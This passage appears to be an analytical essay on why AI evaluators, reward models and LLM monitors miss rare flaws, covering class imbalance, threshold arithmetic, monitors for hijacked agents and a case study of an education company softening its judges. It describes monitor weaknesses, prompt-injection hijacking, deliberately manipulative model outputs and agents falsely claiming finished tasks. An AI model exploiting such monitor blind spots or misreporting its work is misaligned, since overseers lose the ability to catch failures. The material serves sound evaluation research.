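Chu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on an AI safety filter. They trained one copy of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, on a natural mix of 16,267 prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe, and another on a balanced set of 2,336. They tested both on 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts. The published rates work out to eight misses and one false alarm for the copy trained on the natural mix, and five misses and five false alarms for the balanced copy.

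The signal detection criterion was about 0.67 for the natural mix and 0.29 for the balanced one. The formula predicts a difference in the same direction but somewhat larger, at 0.6. There were too few errors to estimate the size of the difference precisely.

Both training sets contained about 1,168 unsafe prompts, but the larger set had some 14,000 more safe ones. The additional safe prompts did not make the filter worse at telling safe from unsafe. The area under its precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks unsafe items above safe ones across all cut-offs, was 0.970 for the natural mix and 0.950 for the balanced set. So adding harmless examples can make flaws rarer without making them harder to recognise. But unsafe prompts still made up 7% of the larger set, which is not very rare, and Llama Guard had already learned a good deal about unsafe text before this training.

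Language models that sort conflict events into types show a larger drop. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares ConfliBERT, a model pretrained on text about conflict, with Confli-mBERT, a general model fine-tuned for the task. The table gives the published rates for common and rare event types, and the d′ and criterion they imply.

| Model | Type of event | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
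|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | Common | 83.0% | 3.7% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| ConfliBERT | Rare | 53.3% | 0.1% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Confli-mBERT | Common | 84.0% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Confli-mBERT | Rare | 25.9% | 0.3% | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The paper attributes the poor results on rare events to a fundamental scarcity of data, but the implied figures suggest that much of the problem is easier to fix. ConfliBERT discriminates rare events at least as well as common ones, and its lower detection rate comes entirely from a stricter criterion. Confli-mBERT discriminates rare events less well, but it would have detected about 77% of them instead of 26% if it had used its criterion for common events. These estimates are rough because each row pools several event types and the rare types may differ from the common ones in other ways.

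*Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Researchers fine-tuned language models to rate threats, using data in which "Low" was by far the most common rating. The models then answered "Low" in over 90% of test cases, whatever the input. Training on only 111 examples of each level worked much better. A model with a strict threshold should still respond to strong evidence, so the training may have done more than shift the threshold. But the models' ratings alone don't show whether they had lost the ability to recognise serious threats or only needed a lower threshold.

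### When the classifier doesn't learn what a flaw looks like

Even a very simple classifier tends to be biased against the rare class when it has few examples of it. King and Zeng (2001) explain why in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. Their data set for predicting wars had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 (0.34%) were of pairs at war.

Suppose a classifier draws a line on a single measurement, with peaceful pairs mostly below it and warring pairs mostly above. Thousands of peaceful pairs are enough to estimate the top of the peaceful range very precisely, but a handful of wars will usually put the bottom of the warring range too high, because the lowest value in a small sample is usually higher than the lowest in the whole population. The classifier therefore draws the line too high and misses more wars than it would from the −6.9 or its equivalent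 alone.

For the simplest case, King and Zeng derive an approximate size for this error. When events are rare, the log-odds come out too low by about 0.5 divided by the number of rare examples. With ten rare examples the error is 0.05, which hardly matters, and with a thousand it is negligible. It depends almost entirely on the number of rare examples, not their share of the data. That is reassuring for a model that is given one or two measurements, but a neural network also has to learn which features of the input to measure.

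Much of the early evidence on neural networks came from image classifiers. In *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) trained networks on artificially unbalanced versions of three standard image collections, then tested them on equal numbers of images from every class. In the harshest test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they kept 1,000 training images for each of 100 classes and ten for each of the other 900. The area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, on a scale where 100 is perfect, fell from 99 to 90.

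That area doesn't depend on the cut-off, so the networks had become worse at telling the classes apart. Buda and colleagues also divided each network's outputs by the share of training images in each class, which removes the constant in the log-odds formula. This raised accuracy but, as they point out, could not make the networks better at telling the classes apart. Imbalance did more damage on harder tasks. It took about 100 times as much imbalance to cause the same damage with handwritten digits as with small colour photographs.

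Buda and colleagues argue that the imbalance itself was a problem, not just the shortage of images, because repeating the rare images improved discrimination for digits and small photographs without adding new information. On ImageNet, repetition slightly reduced discrimination, from about 90 to 88, but they advise caution about that result because separate runs could differ by several points.

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) offers a theoretical reason for the damage. It analyses a simplified network in which only the final layer and the features fed into it can vary. With balanced classes, the best solution spreads the classes evenly apart. With severe imbalance, the rare classes crowd together until the network can't distinguish them, which the paper calls minority collapse. Experiments confirmed the prediction. An evaluator with only two labels, flawed and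 sound, has one rare class, so the result applies mainly to evaluators that have to distinguish several rare kinds of flaw.

All of Buda's networks started from random weights. Today's evaluators usually start from a model pretrained on an enormous amount of text, which may have a good idea of what an overdose or a security hole is before anyone fine-tunes it. Imbalanced fine-tuning can then do a different kind of damage by suppressing that knowledge.

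In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) found this in models that work with both images and text. From each of six image collections, they chose ten classes to be frequent and ten to be rare. In the bird collection, for example, a frequent species had up to 29 training photographs and a rare one had just one. Accuracy on the frequent classes soon approached 100%, but accuracy on the rare ones fell below what the same model had achieved before fine-tuning.

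The researchers then isolated and removed the computation that fine-tuning had added to the original model. The detection rate for rare dishes in a set of food photographs rose from 68% to 89%, and for rare aircraft from 34% to 78%. Evidently, the original model could already recognise many of these classes. Just describing the classes differently when questioning the fine-tuned model also recovered some of the loss, but this typically reduced accuracy on the frequent classes. The results include detection rates but not false alarm rates, so we can't tell from them how much of the suppression was a shift in threshold.

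With a fixed ratio of frequent to rare examples, detection of the rare classes fell almost steadily as they became more similar to the frequent ones. That is a bad sign for evaluators, because a medical answer with one wrong number looks almost exactly like a sound answer.

The Taiwanese filter shows that a model can do badly without relevant examples but may need few of them to improve. Before fine-tuning, Llama Guard missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts. About 69% of the missed prompts used a gossipy question format from Taiwanese internet slang, in which a casual question carries a hateful or otherwise harmful meaning. Fine-tuning raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.654 to 0.970, an improvement that changing the cut-off could not have produced. In a further test, Chu and colleagues used only 1,078 prompts, about half of them unsafe, and the filter detected 97.7% of the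 unsafe ones. A few hundred good examples may thus be enough for a fairly common kind of harm, but nobody has that many examples of a catastrophe that has happened only twice.

### Rebalancing and its side effects

The simplest remedy is to change the mix of training examples. Oversampling repeats the flawed examples until there are as many of them as sound ones, and undersampling discards sound ones. SMOTE, a well-known variant of oversampling, creates artificial examples that lie between real ones. Buda and colleagues found that oversampling nearly always worked best for digits and small photographs, while undersampling often did worse than leaving the data unchanged. In Ben Baruch's study, oversampling raised the detection rate for rare birds from 41% to 57%, but for rare dishes only from 66% to 70%.

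Rebalancing helps simple statistical models less. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews evidence that oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE did not improve discrimination in logistic regression. They changed the balance between misses and false alarms only as much as moving the threshold would have. They also made the predicted probabilities for the rare class far too high. None of the 71 empirical studies the review covered had checked for this.

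Developers can instead keep all the data and multiply the penalty for each flawed example by some weight, so that an error on one flaw counts as much as errors on 999 sound items. In large networks, this can have little effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton tried weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights made a substantial difference early in training, but for most ratios the effect disappeared after enough training. A later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion and included tests with different class ratios.

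Weighting probably loses its effect because a large network can fit every training example. Once the network gives each known flaw a probability close to 1, the remaining penalty is so small that multiplying it by 256 makes little difference. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides a formal theory of this. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a standard way of keeping a network's parameters small, restored some of the effect. Fine-tuning also often stops early. Chu and colleagues went through their data about once, so weighting might still work in a case like theirs.

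The same finding qualifies the argument about the −6.9. A network that has fitted all its training examples no longer outputs the true probabilities, so the constant it learned may differ from ln(π/(1−π)). *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore estimates the constant from the network's own predictions instead of from the training data. In its tests, correcting for the estimated constant raised the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

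Focal loss changes the penalty according to how hard an example is. It replaces −ln(p), where p is now the probability given to the correct label, with

−α(1 − p)^γ ln(p)

Here α is a weight for the class, and γ controls how strongly the loss discounts easy examples. With γ = 2, the penalty for an easy example with p = 0.99 is multiplied by 0.0001, and the penalty for a doubtful one with p = 0.5 is multiplied by 0.25. The combined penalty from thousands of obviously harmless outputs then no longer outweighs the penalty from a few difficult ones. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) adopted this loss for tasks in which about 4% to 12% of the training examples were positive. Without it, language models usually had very high accuracy but separated positives from negatives poorly, which a lower cut-off can't fix.

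After rebalancing, a classifier's probabilities refer to an artificial world in which flaws are common. To get back to the real one, the developer has to subtract the constant for the training data and add the constant for the real prevalence, p:

corrected log-odds = log-odds − ln(π/(1−π)) + ln(p/(1−p))

King and Zeng give this correction for logistic regression, where it changes only the intercept, the constant that the model adds to every score. Suppose a classifier trained on a balanced set gives an output a 90% probability of being flawed, and the true prevalence is 0.1%. The odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 999, so the corrected probability is 0.9%. The correction also lets researchers collect less data. King and Zeng recommend collecting data on every available war but seldom on more than two to five times as many peaceful cases, and they estimate that this can save up to 99% of variable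 data-collection costs.

But if the developer corrects the probabilities and then flags only outputs above 50%, that restores the strict criterion. The developer should instead set the cut-off by weighing the harm of missing a flaw against the harm of flagging a sound output.

Menon and colleagues introduced a version for many classes, known as logit adjustment, in 2021. The developer subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from that class's score, as derived in *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023). This removes the shift in threshold, so any remaining difference must have another cause. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested a method that included logit adjustment on a set of small photographs in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The method reached 62% accuracy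 on the classes with many images and 26% on those with few. Adding balanced sampling raised accuracy on the rare classes to 31% but lowered it to 49% on the common ones.

Even in theory, logit adjustment works only if each class looks the same in training as it does in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this condition is hard to meet for rare classes, since a few examples can't represent all the forms the class may take. This is especially clear for flawed outputs. Ten training examples of dangerous medical advice may all involve wrong doses, and the next case the evaluator sees in use may be a failure to mention an allergy.

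### Reward models and the price of ignoring a flaw

Reward models learn from comparisons between two answers, so the argument has to change. The usual method rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) sets it out, the penalty for each pair is

−ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where r is the score from the reward model and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the difference in scores into a probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is logistic regression on differences in reward. Every pair has one winner and one loser, and a constant added to both scores cancels out. A reward model therefore can't acquire a general −6.9 against finding flaws. What can be rare is a pair in which a serious flaw decides which answer wins.

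If 100 out of 100,000 comparisons (0.1%) depend on a severe flaw, a reward model that ignores the flaw and guesses on those pairs still gets about 50 of them right. The other 50 lower its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. Its average penalty rises by at most 0.0007, since the penalty for a guess is ln 2, about 0.69, and it guesses on one pair in a thousand. A developer would hardly notice either change. RewardBench, a common test of reward models, has 2,977 comparisons according to the subset sizes in *RightDiff* (2026), so 0.05 points there amounts to one or two comparisons.

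A small penalty can still teach a model something. If the flawed answer loses every time, all 100 comparisons lower its score, and a model that can recognise the flaw should eventually learn to mark it down, though rarity slows this. The bigger difficulty is that the two answers also differ in many other ways, and a comparison doesn't record which difference decided the result.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that these models therefore rely on features that preferred answers share across the whole data set, such as a polite tone or a lot of detail, even where those features are irrelevant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured such preferences in reward models and LLM judges, and found an 89.5% preference for structured answers and a 60.1% preference for wordy ones. It traced these preferences partly to training data in which the preferred and rejected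 answers differed in these respects. If dangerous answers are also detailed and well organised, a reward model with these preferences will choose them more often than it would by guessing.

*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected answer in the comparison data is obviously bad, a model may learn to prefer a certain format or a refusal but not subtle truthfulness. An answer with one lethal error is not obviously bad, so an evaluator trained on such comparisons may not learn to reject it.

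Comparisons also don't measure how bad a flaw is. The gap in scores that best fits the data depends only on how reliably one answer beats the other. If annotators overlook a flaw often enough to prefer the flawed answer 30% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, whether the flaw is a clumsy phrase or an overdose. Training can supply the missing information. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), a reward model became better at ranking answers by severity mainly because its developers had added examples built to teach that ranking. They tested it mostly on pairs built the same way and do not claim that the skill extends to very different ones.

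No one seems to have published an experiment that varies only how often severe flaws appear in a reward model's training data and measures how many the model then misses. The arithmetic about the 0.05 points is sound, but how real reward models handle such pairs is largely untested.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*. They trained a reward model to judge each sentence of an answer to a search query as correct or incorrect, using data in which 86.86% of the answers were correct. After ordinary fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning to reward accurate verdicts. With this reward alone, the model became worse at finding incorrect sentences than it had been after fine-tuning, and its performance kept falling as training continued. An extra reward for judging whether each sentence matched its sources did not stop the decline.

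A bonus for catching an incorrect sentence, combined with a penalty for missing one, did stop it. The F1 score for incorrect sentences then rose slightly, from 0.338 after fine-tuning to 0.345, whereas it had fallen in the other versions. This fits the view that when most of what a model evaluates is correct, it can get most of its reward by approving everything. But errors were not very rare in these data, few were likely to be catastrophic, and Ma and colleagues did not vary the error rate.

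*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) did vary the balance of its data, but only between different people's preferences. When one preference had ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward became biased and later performance suffered. Systems that relied mainly on this reward did well only on tasks that suited the majority preference, but they remained safe on all tasks. It is unclear whether a rare preference against severe flaws would survive in the same conditions.

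Other tests deal with flaw density, or how small a flaw is within an answer, rather than how rare flaws are. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) planted single errors of fact or safety in long answers and found that reward models' accuracy depended on where in the answer the error was. Accuracy also varied with answer length for models that write out their verdict, while models that output only a score were less affected by length. Tests with planted errors may overstate the models' accuracy, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble with errors that arose naturally than with deliberately induced ones.

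*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies language models trained on an imperfect reward. It finds that reward errors are benign when they concern outputs the language model hardly ever produces, since those outputs scarcely affect training. That is reassuring about ordinary quality, but less so about catastrophes. A flaw in one answer out of 100,000 has almost no effect on training, yet it will appear about ten times in every million answers, and a reward model that doesn't penalize it won't train the language model to stop producing it.

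### Judges without a training prevalence

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that the argument applies only to models trained on labelled examples of the task. Many judges are general language models instructed to look for flaws. Their developers never trained them on outputs of which 0.1% were flawed, so there is no π to put into the formula. Ben Baruch's results even suggest that such a model could spot rare cases better than one fine-tuned on imbalanced data.

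A prompted judge still has some built-in tendency to say "flawed", which comes from its pretraining and whatever its developers did afterwards. The strength of that tendency is unknown and can vary from one label to the next. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) had language models assign topics to Reuters news stories without training on the task. The base model assigned some topics too often and most of the rare ones not often enough. A version trained to follow instructions came much closer to the true frequencies, with an average error of 5.5 percentage points instead of 10.5. But it assigned "trade" far too often, whereas the base model had not assigned it often enough.

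Ghafouri's judges differed in the same way. On identical hospital records, the smaller gpt-oss model had a much stricter criterion for flagging flaws than the larger one. The larger model raised frequent false alarms, which would be surprising if it had a built-in expectation that flaws are rare.

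## The view that rarity brings false alarms, not misses

An LLM judge may start out strict or lenient, but its criterion doesn't shift during an ordinary screening job. Its weights are fixed, and each output arrives in a separate call that contains only the instructions and that output, so its verdict on the 5,000th output can't depend on the 4,999 before it. Unlike a human screener, it gets no information about how rare flaws are unless the instructions include it.

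On this view, the detection rate for a given kind of flaw is a fixed property of the evaluator. An evaluator that catches 90% of wrong doses when half of all answers contain one will also catch 90% when one answer in a million does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) formally state the premise that a change in prevalence leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged.

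This follows logically for a classifier that always gives the same input the same score. An LLM judge can answer the same question differently from one call to the next, but that variation doesn't depend on the other outputs either. It can also be small. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 calls to each of two LLM monitors, the repeat matched the original 97% of the time.

If the view is right, developers can measure detection and false alarm rates on a test set in which half the outputs are flawed and expect both rates to hold in use, although precision will fall, possibly sharply.

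### Ten flaws in 100,000 outputs

Suppose an evaluator screens 100,000 outputs, of which 10 are flawed. It detects 90% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. It therefore catches nine of the ten flawed outputs but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 sound ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

With prevalence p, the general rule is

odds that a flag is correct = (p/(1−p)) × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

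In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real flaw by 90, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they end at about 1 to 111. Perfect detection would barely help, since it would catch only one more real flaw, against 1,000 false alarms. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes using a language model to label rare violations on an online platform, gives a milder example. If 0.1% of items break a rule, a false alarm rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false.

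Stefan Axelsson described this arithmetic in 2000 for systems that detect computer intrusions, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists it among the main causes of alert fatigue. The survey cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

### Good detectors with mostly false alarms

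Several studies from 2026 apply the same arithmetic to evaluators of AI systems. Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors of hijacked agents. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. The detectors examine a record of the tools the agent used and score how likely the agent is to have been hijacked.

One detector was a simple statistical model that used counts of the tools an agent called and ten features of its behaviour, such as how many calls it made. Its AUROC was 0.879, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen hijacked run a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one 88% of the time. The researchers set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On 831 attacked and 825 sound runs outside the training data, the detector caught 77% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 19% of the sound runs.

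In that test, about 80% of the alarms were real. If only 2% of runs were hijacked, the same rates would give a precision of 7.6%, or 12 false alarms for every real one. At 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%. But Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors, and attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

Precision also depended heavily on the kind of harmless run. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At 2% prevalence, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A developer who knows the prevalence but tests on unusually easy harmless runs will still underestimate the number of false alarms.

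Most alarms from the LLM monitor tested would still be false if 2% of runs were hijacked. With AlignmentCheck, a published prompt, a language model checks whether each of an agent's actions serves a goal the user never set. Using an open Llama model, it caught 90% of hijacked runs on a second benchmark but also flagged 17% of benign runs, which implies a precision of 9.6% at that prevalence. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the implied precision was 32% on that benchmark and 5.4% on the first.

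Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, studied subtler flaws by making two small language models produce manipulative answers, such as promoting Mercedes whenever a user asked about cars or making emotionally vulnerable users feel guilty. Their test set covered ten kinds of manipulation and roughly 4,000 answers, about half of them manipulative. When they told GPT-4.1 to look for needless refusals of harmless questions, it caught 99% of them, with false alarms on 24% of the other answers. In the balanced test, 82% of its flags were correct. At the same detection and false alarm rates, 18% of flags would be correct if 5% of answers were flawed, and 0.4% if 0.1% were flawed.

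In real auditing, nobody knows in advance which kind of manipulation to look for, so Srivastav and colleagues also told the judges to look for manipulation in general, without naming a kind. The table averages four judges' results over the ten kinds and adds the d′, criterion and precision that those averages imply.

| Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion | Precision at 1% prevalence |
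|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 1.7 | −1.3 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 7% |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 12% |

The four judges separate manipulative from harmless answers about equally well. They differ mainly in how much evidence they require, so their miss rates range from 2% to 52%. These figures are rough, because a judge's criterion can vary from one kind of manipulation to another. Still, every judge graded the same balanced test set, so rarity at the time of judging can't explain why o3 missed half of the manipulation.

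A balanced test can also make the wrong judge look best. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.77 and o3 only 0.57, but o3 has the highest precision of the four judges when manipulation is rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented references in scientific papers, finds the same pattern. If 2% of references were invented, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, and a more cautious tool with a lower detection rate would do better. Ranking tools by the ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate gives an order that carries over from a test set to any prevalence.

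*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict that an agent will do something unethical from earlier steps that each look acceptable. The paper calculates precision for a prevalence of 8%, roughly the share of user queries to chatbots that are malicious, and acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often the models themselves misbehave. Gemma3-27B missed 14% of the unethical sequences, but only 35% of its flags would be correct at that prevalence. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical sequences.

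The researchers asked for a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, standards they call lenient. No model met both across all five subject areas, though GPT-5.4 did on academic scenarios. Its perfect precision might not hold at a much lower prevalence. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 1,000 sound sequences could still have an actual false alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, if one sequence in 10,000 were unethical, about 98% of the monitor's flags would be false.

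An evaluator can do reasonably well when flaws are moderately common. In *StepShield* (2026), an LLM judge detected 95.4% of the rogue agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the agents in the test were rogue, about 60% of its flags were correct. If only one in 10,000 agents were rogue, about one in 590 of the same judge's flags would be correct.

These researchers measured error rates on test sets with many flaws, then calculated precision at lower prevalences by assuming the rates would stay the same. None of them ran an evaluator on data with one flaw in a thousand and counted what it missed. Their results therefore show how bad false alarms get if the view is right. The support for a constant miss rate comes from how separate calls work.

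### How false alarms turn into misses

A fixed detection rate is of little use if the threshold that produces it is impractical. Operators who face 1,000 false alarms for every nine real ones will probably raise the threshold, causing the evaluator to miss some flaws it would have caught.

The size of the loss depends on d′. The next table is for an evaluator with a d′ of 3 and 100,000 outputs, of which 10 are flawed, as before. The first row uses the threshold that catches 90% of the flaws, and each later row uses a higher threshold, chosen so that a given share of the alarms is real.

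| Share of alarms that are real | Detection rate | Flaws missed, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 1 | about 4,290 |
| 1% | 71% | 3 | about 700 |
| 10% | 33% | 7 | about 30 |
| 50% | 10.5% | 9 | about 1 |

At this prevalence, an operator who requires half of the alarms to be real will catch about 10% of flaws. At a prevalence of 1%, the same operator would catch 71%. The evaluator is equally capable in both cases and has no information about how rare flaws are. The operator's choice of threshold reproduces the low-prevalence effect, so the evaluator misses a larger share of flaws when they are rarer.

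The evaluator in the earlier example, with its 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, has a d′ of about 3.6. Under the same demand that half of its alarms be real, it would catch 36% of the flaws. An evaluator would need a d′ of about 5 to meet that demand and still catch 90%.

An LLM judge that returns only a verdict has no numerical threshold to raise, but its operators can change its instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that switching from a strict safety policy to a lenient one reversed between 32% and 71% of judges' verdicts. Edits that didn't change the policy's meaning, such as moving an exception to a different place, also reversed some verdicts. So a team that rewrites a rubric to reduce false alarms may change the criterion more than it intended.

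Operators may also fix the number of alarms that reviewers will read, which forces the threshold up when an evaluator is bad at telling flawed outputs from benign ones. Abbasi and colleagues saw this with a neural network that detected attacks from the sequence of tools an agent used. It caught 68% of attacks on familiar tools, but raised far more false alarms in subject areas where all the tools were new. When they reset the threshold to restore the usual number of alarms, the network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks at 2% prevalence.

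When reviewers can read only a fixed share of outputs, a better evaluator helps them catch many more flaws than a better threshold can. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claimed to have completed a task, such as issuing a refund, when they had not. On customer-service tasks, none of the five LLM judges reached an AUROC above 0.65 with any prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Simple classifiers trained on word frequencies reached 0.83. When reviewers could read the same share of runs, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge.

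If nobody raises the threshold, flaws can still be missed at the next stage, because reviewers may stop reading the alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of statistical alerts a day about health data. They abandoned the alerts, went back to inspecting the data by hand, and missed important events, especially in smaller regions. They also couldn't tell whether a dull set of alerts meant a quiet day or a badly tuned system.

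Even reviewers who read every alarm may miss flaws, because the evaluator's precision is the prevalence they face. If 9 of 1,009 flagged outputs are flawed, that prevalence is less than 1%. The volunteers in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment missed 30% of their targets at 1% prevalence. Reviewers who did equally badly would miss about three of the nine flaws that the evaluator had caught. The comparison is loose, since reading a flagged answer is not much like searching a cluttered picture, but the reviewers would have many chances to learn that most alarms are false.

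Defenders of the view can reply that all of these misses come from decisions about staffing and thresholds, and that operators can make better ones, for example by adding a second check. Suppose another evaluator with the same rates examines the 1,009 flagged outputs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first evaluator's. It would flag about eight of the nine real flaws and ten of the 1,000 false alarms. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real, and the pair would still catch 81% of the flaws. Raising the first evaluator's threshold to reach a similar precision would catch 36%. The gain from a second evaluator shrinks if both tend to flag the same harmless outputs.

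Operators can also set a minimum detection rate before they start cutting false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* tunes its prompts to minimise false alarms subject to a constraint on recall. But to enforce a minimum, operators have to know the detection rate for the flaws they care about, and for rare catastrophic flaws that is usually the hardest number to get.

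### An educational company turns down its alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool dealt with all of this in practice. The company makes AI tools that millions of teachers use. It runs LLM judges on the tools' outputs after the fact, each looking for one kind of failure, such as a mishandled disclosure of self-harm, a false claim or a cut-off response. Analysts review the flags and decide whether the product needs to change. A separate system moderates conversations in real time.

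Over six months, the judges carried out 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. The team had a second LLM judge re-examine every reported failure, and it did not confirm 94% of them. The team never had it re-examine the outputs that had passed, so the exercise provided evidence about false alarms but not about misses.

The team then changed 21 evaluators in three ways. Some now run the same judge up to five times and send the output to the main queue only if every run reports a failure. Some use a different model. The team also softened most of the rubrics. Ten evaluators now pass anything that is a judgment call. Eleven judge the response as a whole, so no single checklist item can trigger a failure. Six fail a response only if the problem dominates it, and "a single local instance is not enough".

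Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new evaluators on 2,482 synthetic cases designed to be difficult. The old evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. The new ones raised 88, of which 43 (48.9%) were correct. The team audited the two sets of flags differently, checking the new ones entirely by hand but using fixed rules to dismiss many of the old ones.

The number of correct flags rose as false alarms fell, so the team didn't just trade one kind of error for the other. Better models probably helped, and the team also made some rubrics stricter about important failures. If the two audits are comparable, the old evaluators, despite their many flags, had missed at least 19 problems that the new ones caught. But 30 of the 43 correct flags were for cut-off or malformed responses, which are far from catastrophic. Nobody labelled the cases that neither version flagged,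 so the overall miss rate is unknown.

To check that the new evaluators still caught severe failures, the team built a separate set of 570 synthetic examples, and human reviewers confirmed that each was unambiguous. The evaluators caught all of them. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 73.5% for the evaluator with the fewest cases (12) and 95.4% for student safety (79 cases).

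The check led the team to reject one proposed rubric for student safety because it passed a response that answered a student's academic question and ignored obvious signs of distress. But the 100% was partly a condition for selection, since an evaluator in the most critical category could not go into use unless it caught all of its severe cases. The team also kept a case only if several LLM judges agreed that it was a failure. That removes the cases LLM judges are most likely to miss, which matter most for estimating misses. Rohlfs and colleagues say that the figure isn't an estimate of recall and doesn't cover moderate or borderline failures.

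The rule that every run must agree shows why obvious cases are a weak test. If a judge reports an obvious flaw 99.9% of the time, three runs out of three will almost always report it. If it reports a subtler flaw 70% of the time and the runs are independent, all three will report it only 34% of the time, and all five only 17%. A test set of obvious flaws can therefore show perfect detection before and after the rule is adopted, while detection of subtler flaws falls by half or more.

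An evaluator that required a problem to dominate the response would miss a single lethal dose in a page of sound advice. MagicSchool applied this requirement only to matters such as excessive praise, reading level and writing style, and to none of its four critical evaluators. However, its factual accuracy evaluator now judges the response as a whole, and the published results don't show how it handles one dangerous error among many correct statements.

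Rohlfs and colleagues judged that wasted attention was a bigger problem than the added risk of a miss, and they warn that the unanimity rule would be inappropriate for front-line moderation. Their judgment seems reasonable for a system meant to find recurring product faults, because evaluators that miss a fault get another chance when it recurs, whereas an evaluator that has to stop a catastrophe may get only one chance.

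### Where the premise fails

The argument from separate calls holds only if the calls are separate and the evaluator doesn't change. Developers often put many outputs in one prompt to save money, which lets the evaluator compare them and, in principle, notice that nearly all are sound.

A judge can also see earlier decisions when making a new one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) lists several ordinary ways an earlier score can end up in a later call, such as a tag on a revised document or the result of a previous round of self-evaluation. Some systems deliberately retrieve similar past cases to guide a new decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of those cases separately from their recorded outcomes, and found that the facts and the outcomes pushed decisions in opposite directions.

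The facts produced a contrast effect, which fits an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that models rate a document as less relevant after judging highly relevant ones. By the same logic, a flawed output might stand out more after a long run of sound ones. But a long run of recorded approvals should make another approval more likely. A history of outputs in which almost all were sound and almost all passed would have both effects, so it could raise or lower the miss rate.

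Earlier context may not matter much for most verdicts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most safety judges kept a large majority of their verdicts when given new information about the context. The verdicts that changed were mainly on examples with words that are uncommon in a large collection of training text. Temkit likewise found in 2026 that the tone of earlier turns in a conversation shifted verdicts most when the model was uncertain. Earlier context may therefore matter more for rare catastrophes, which may well be unfamiliar to the judge and leave it uncertain.

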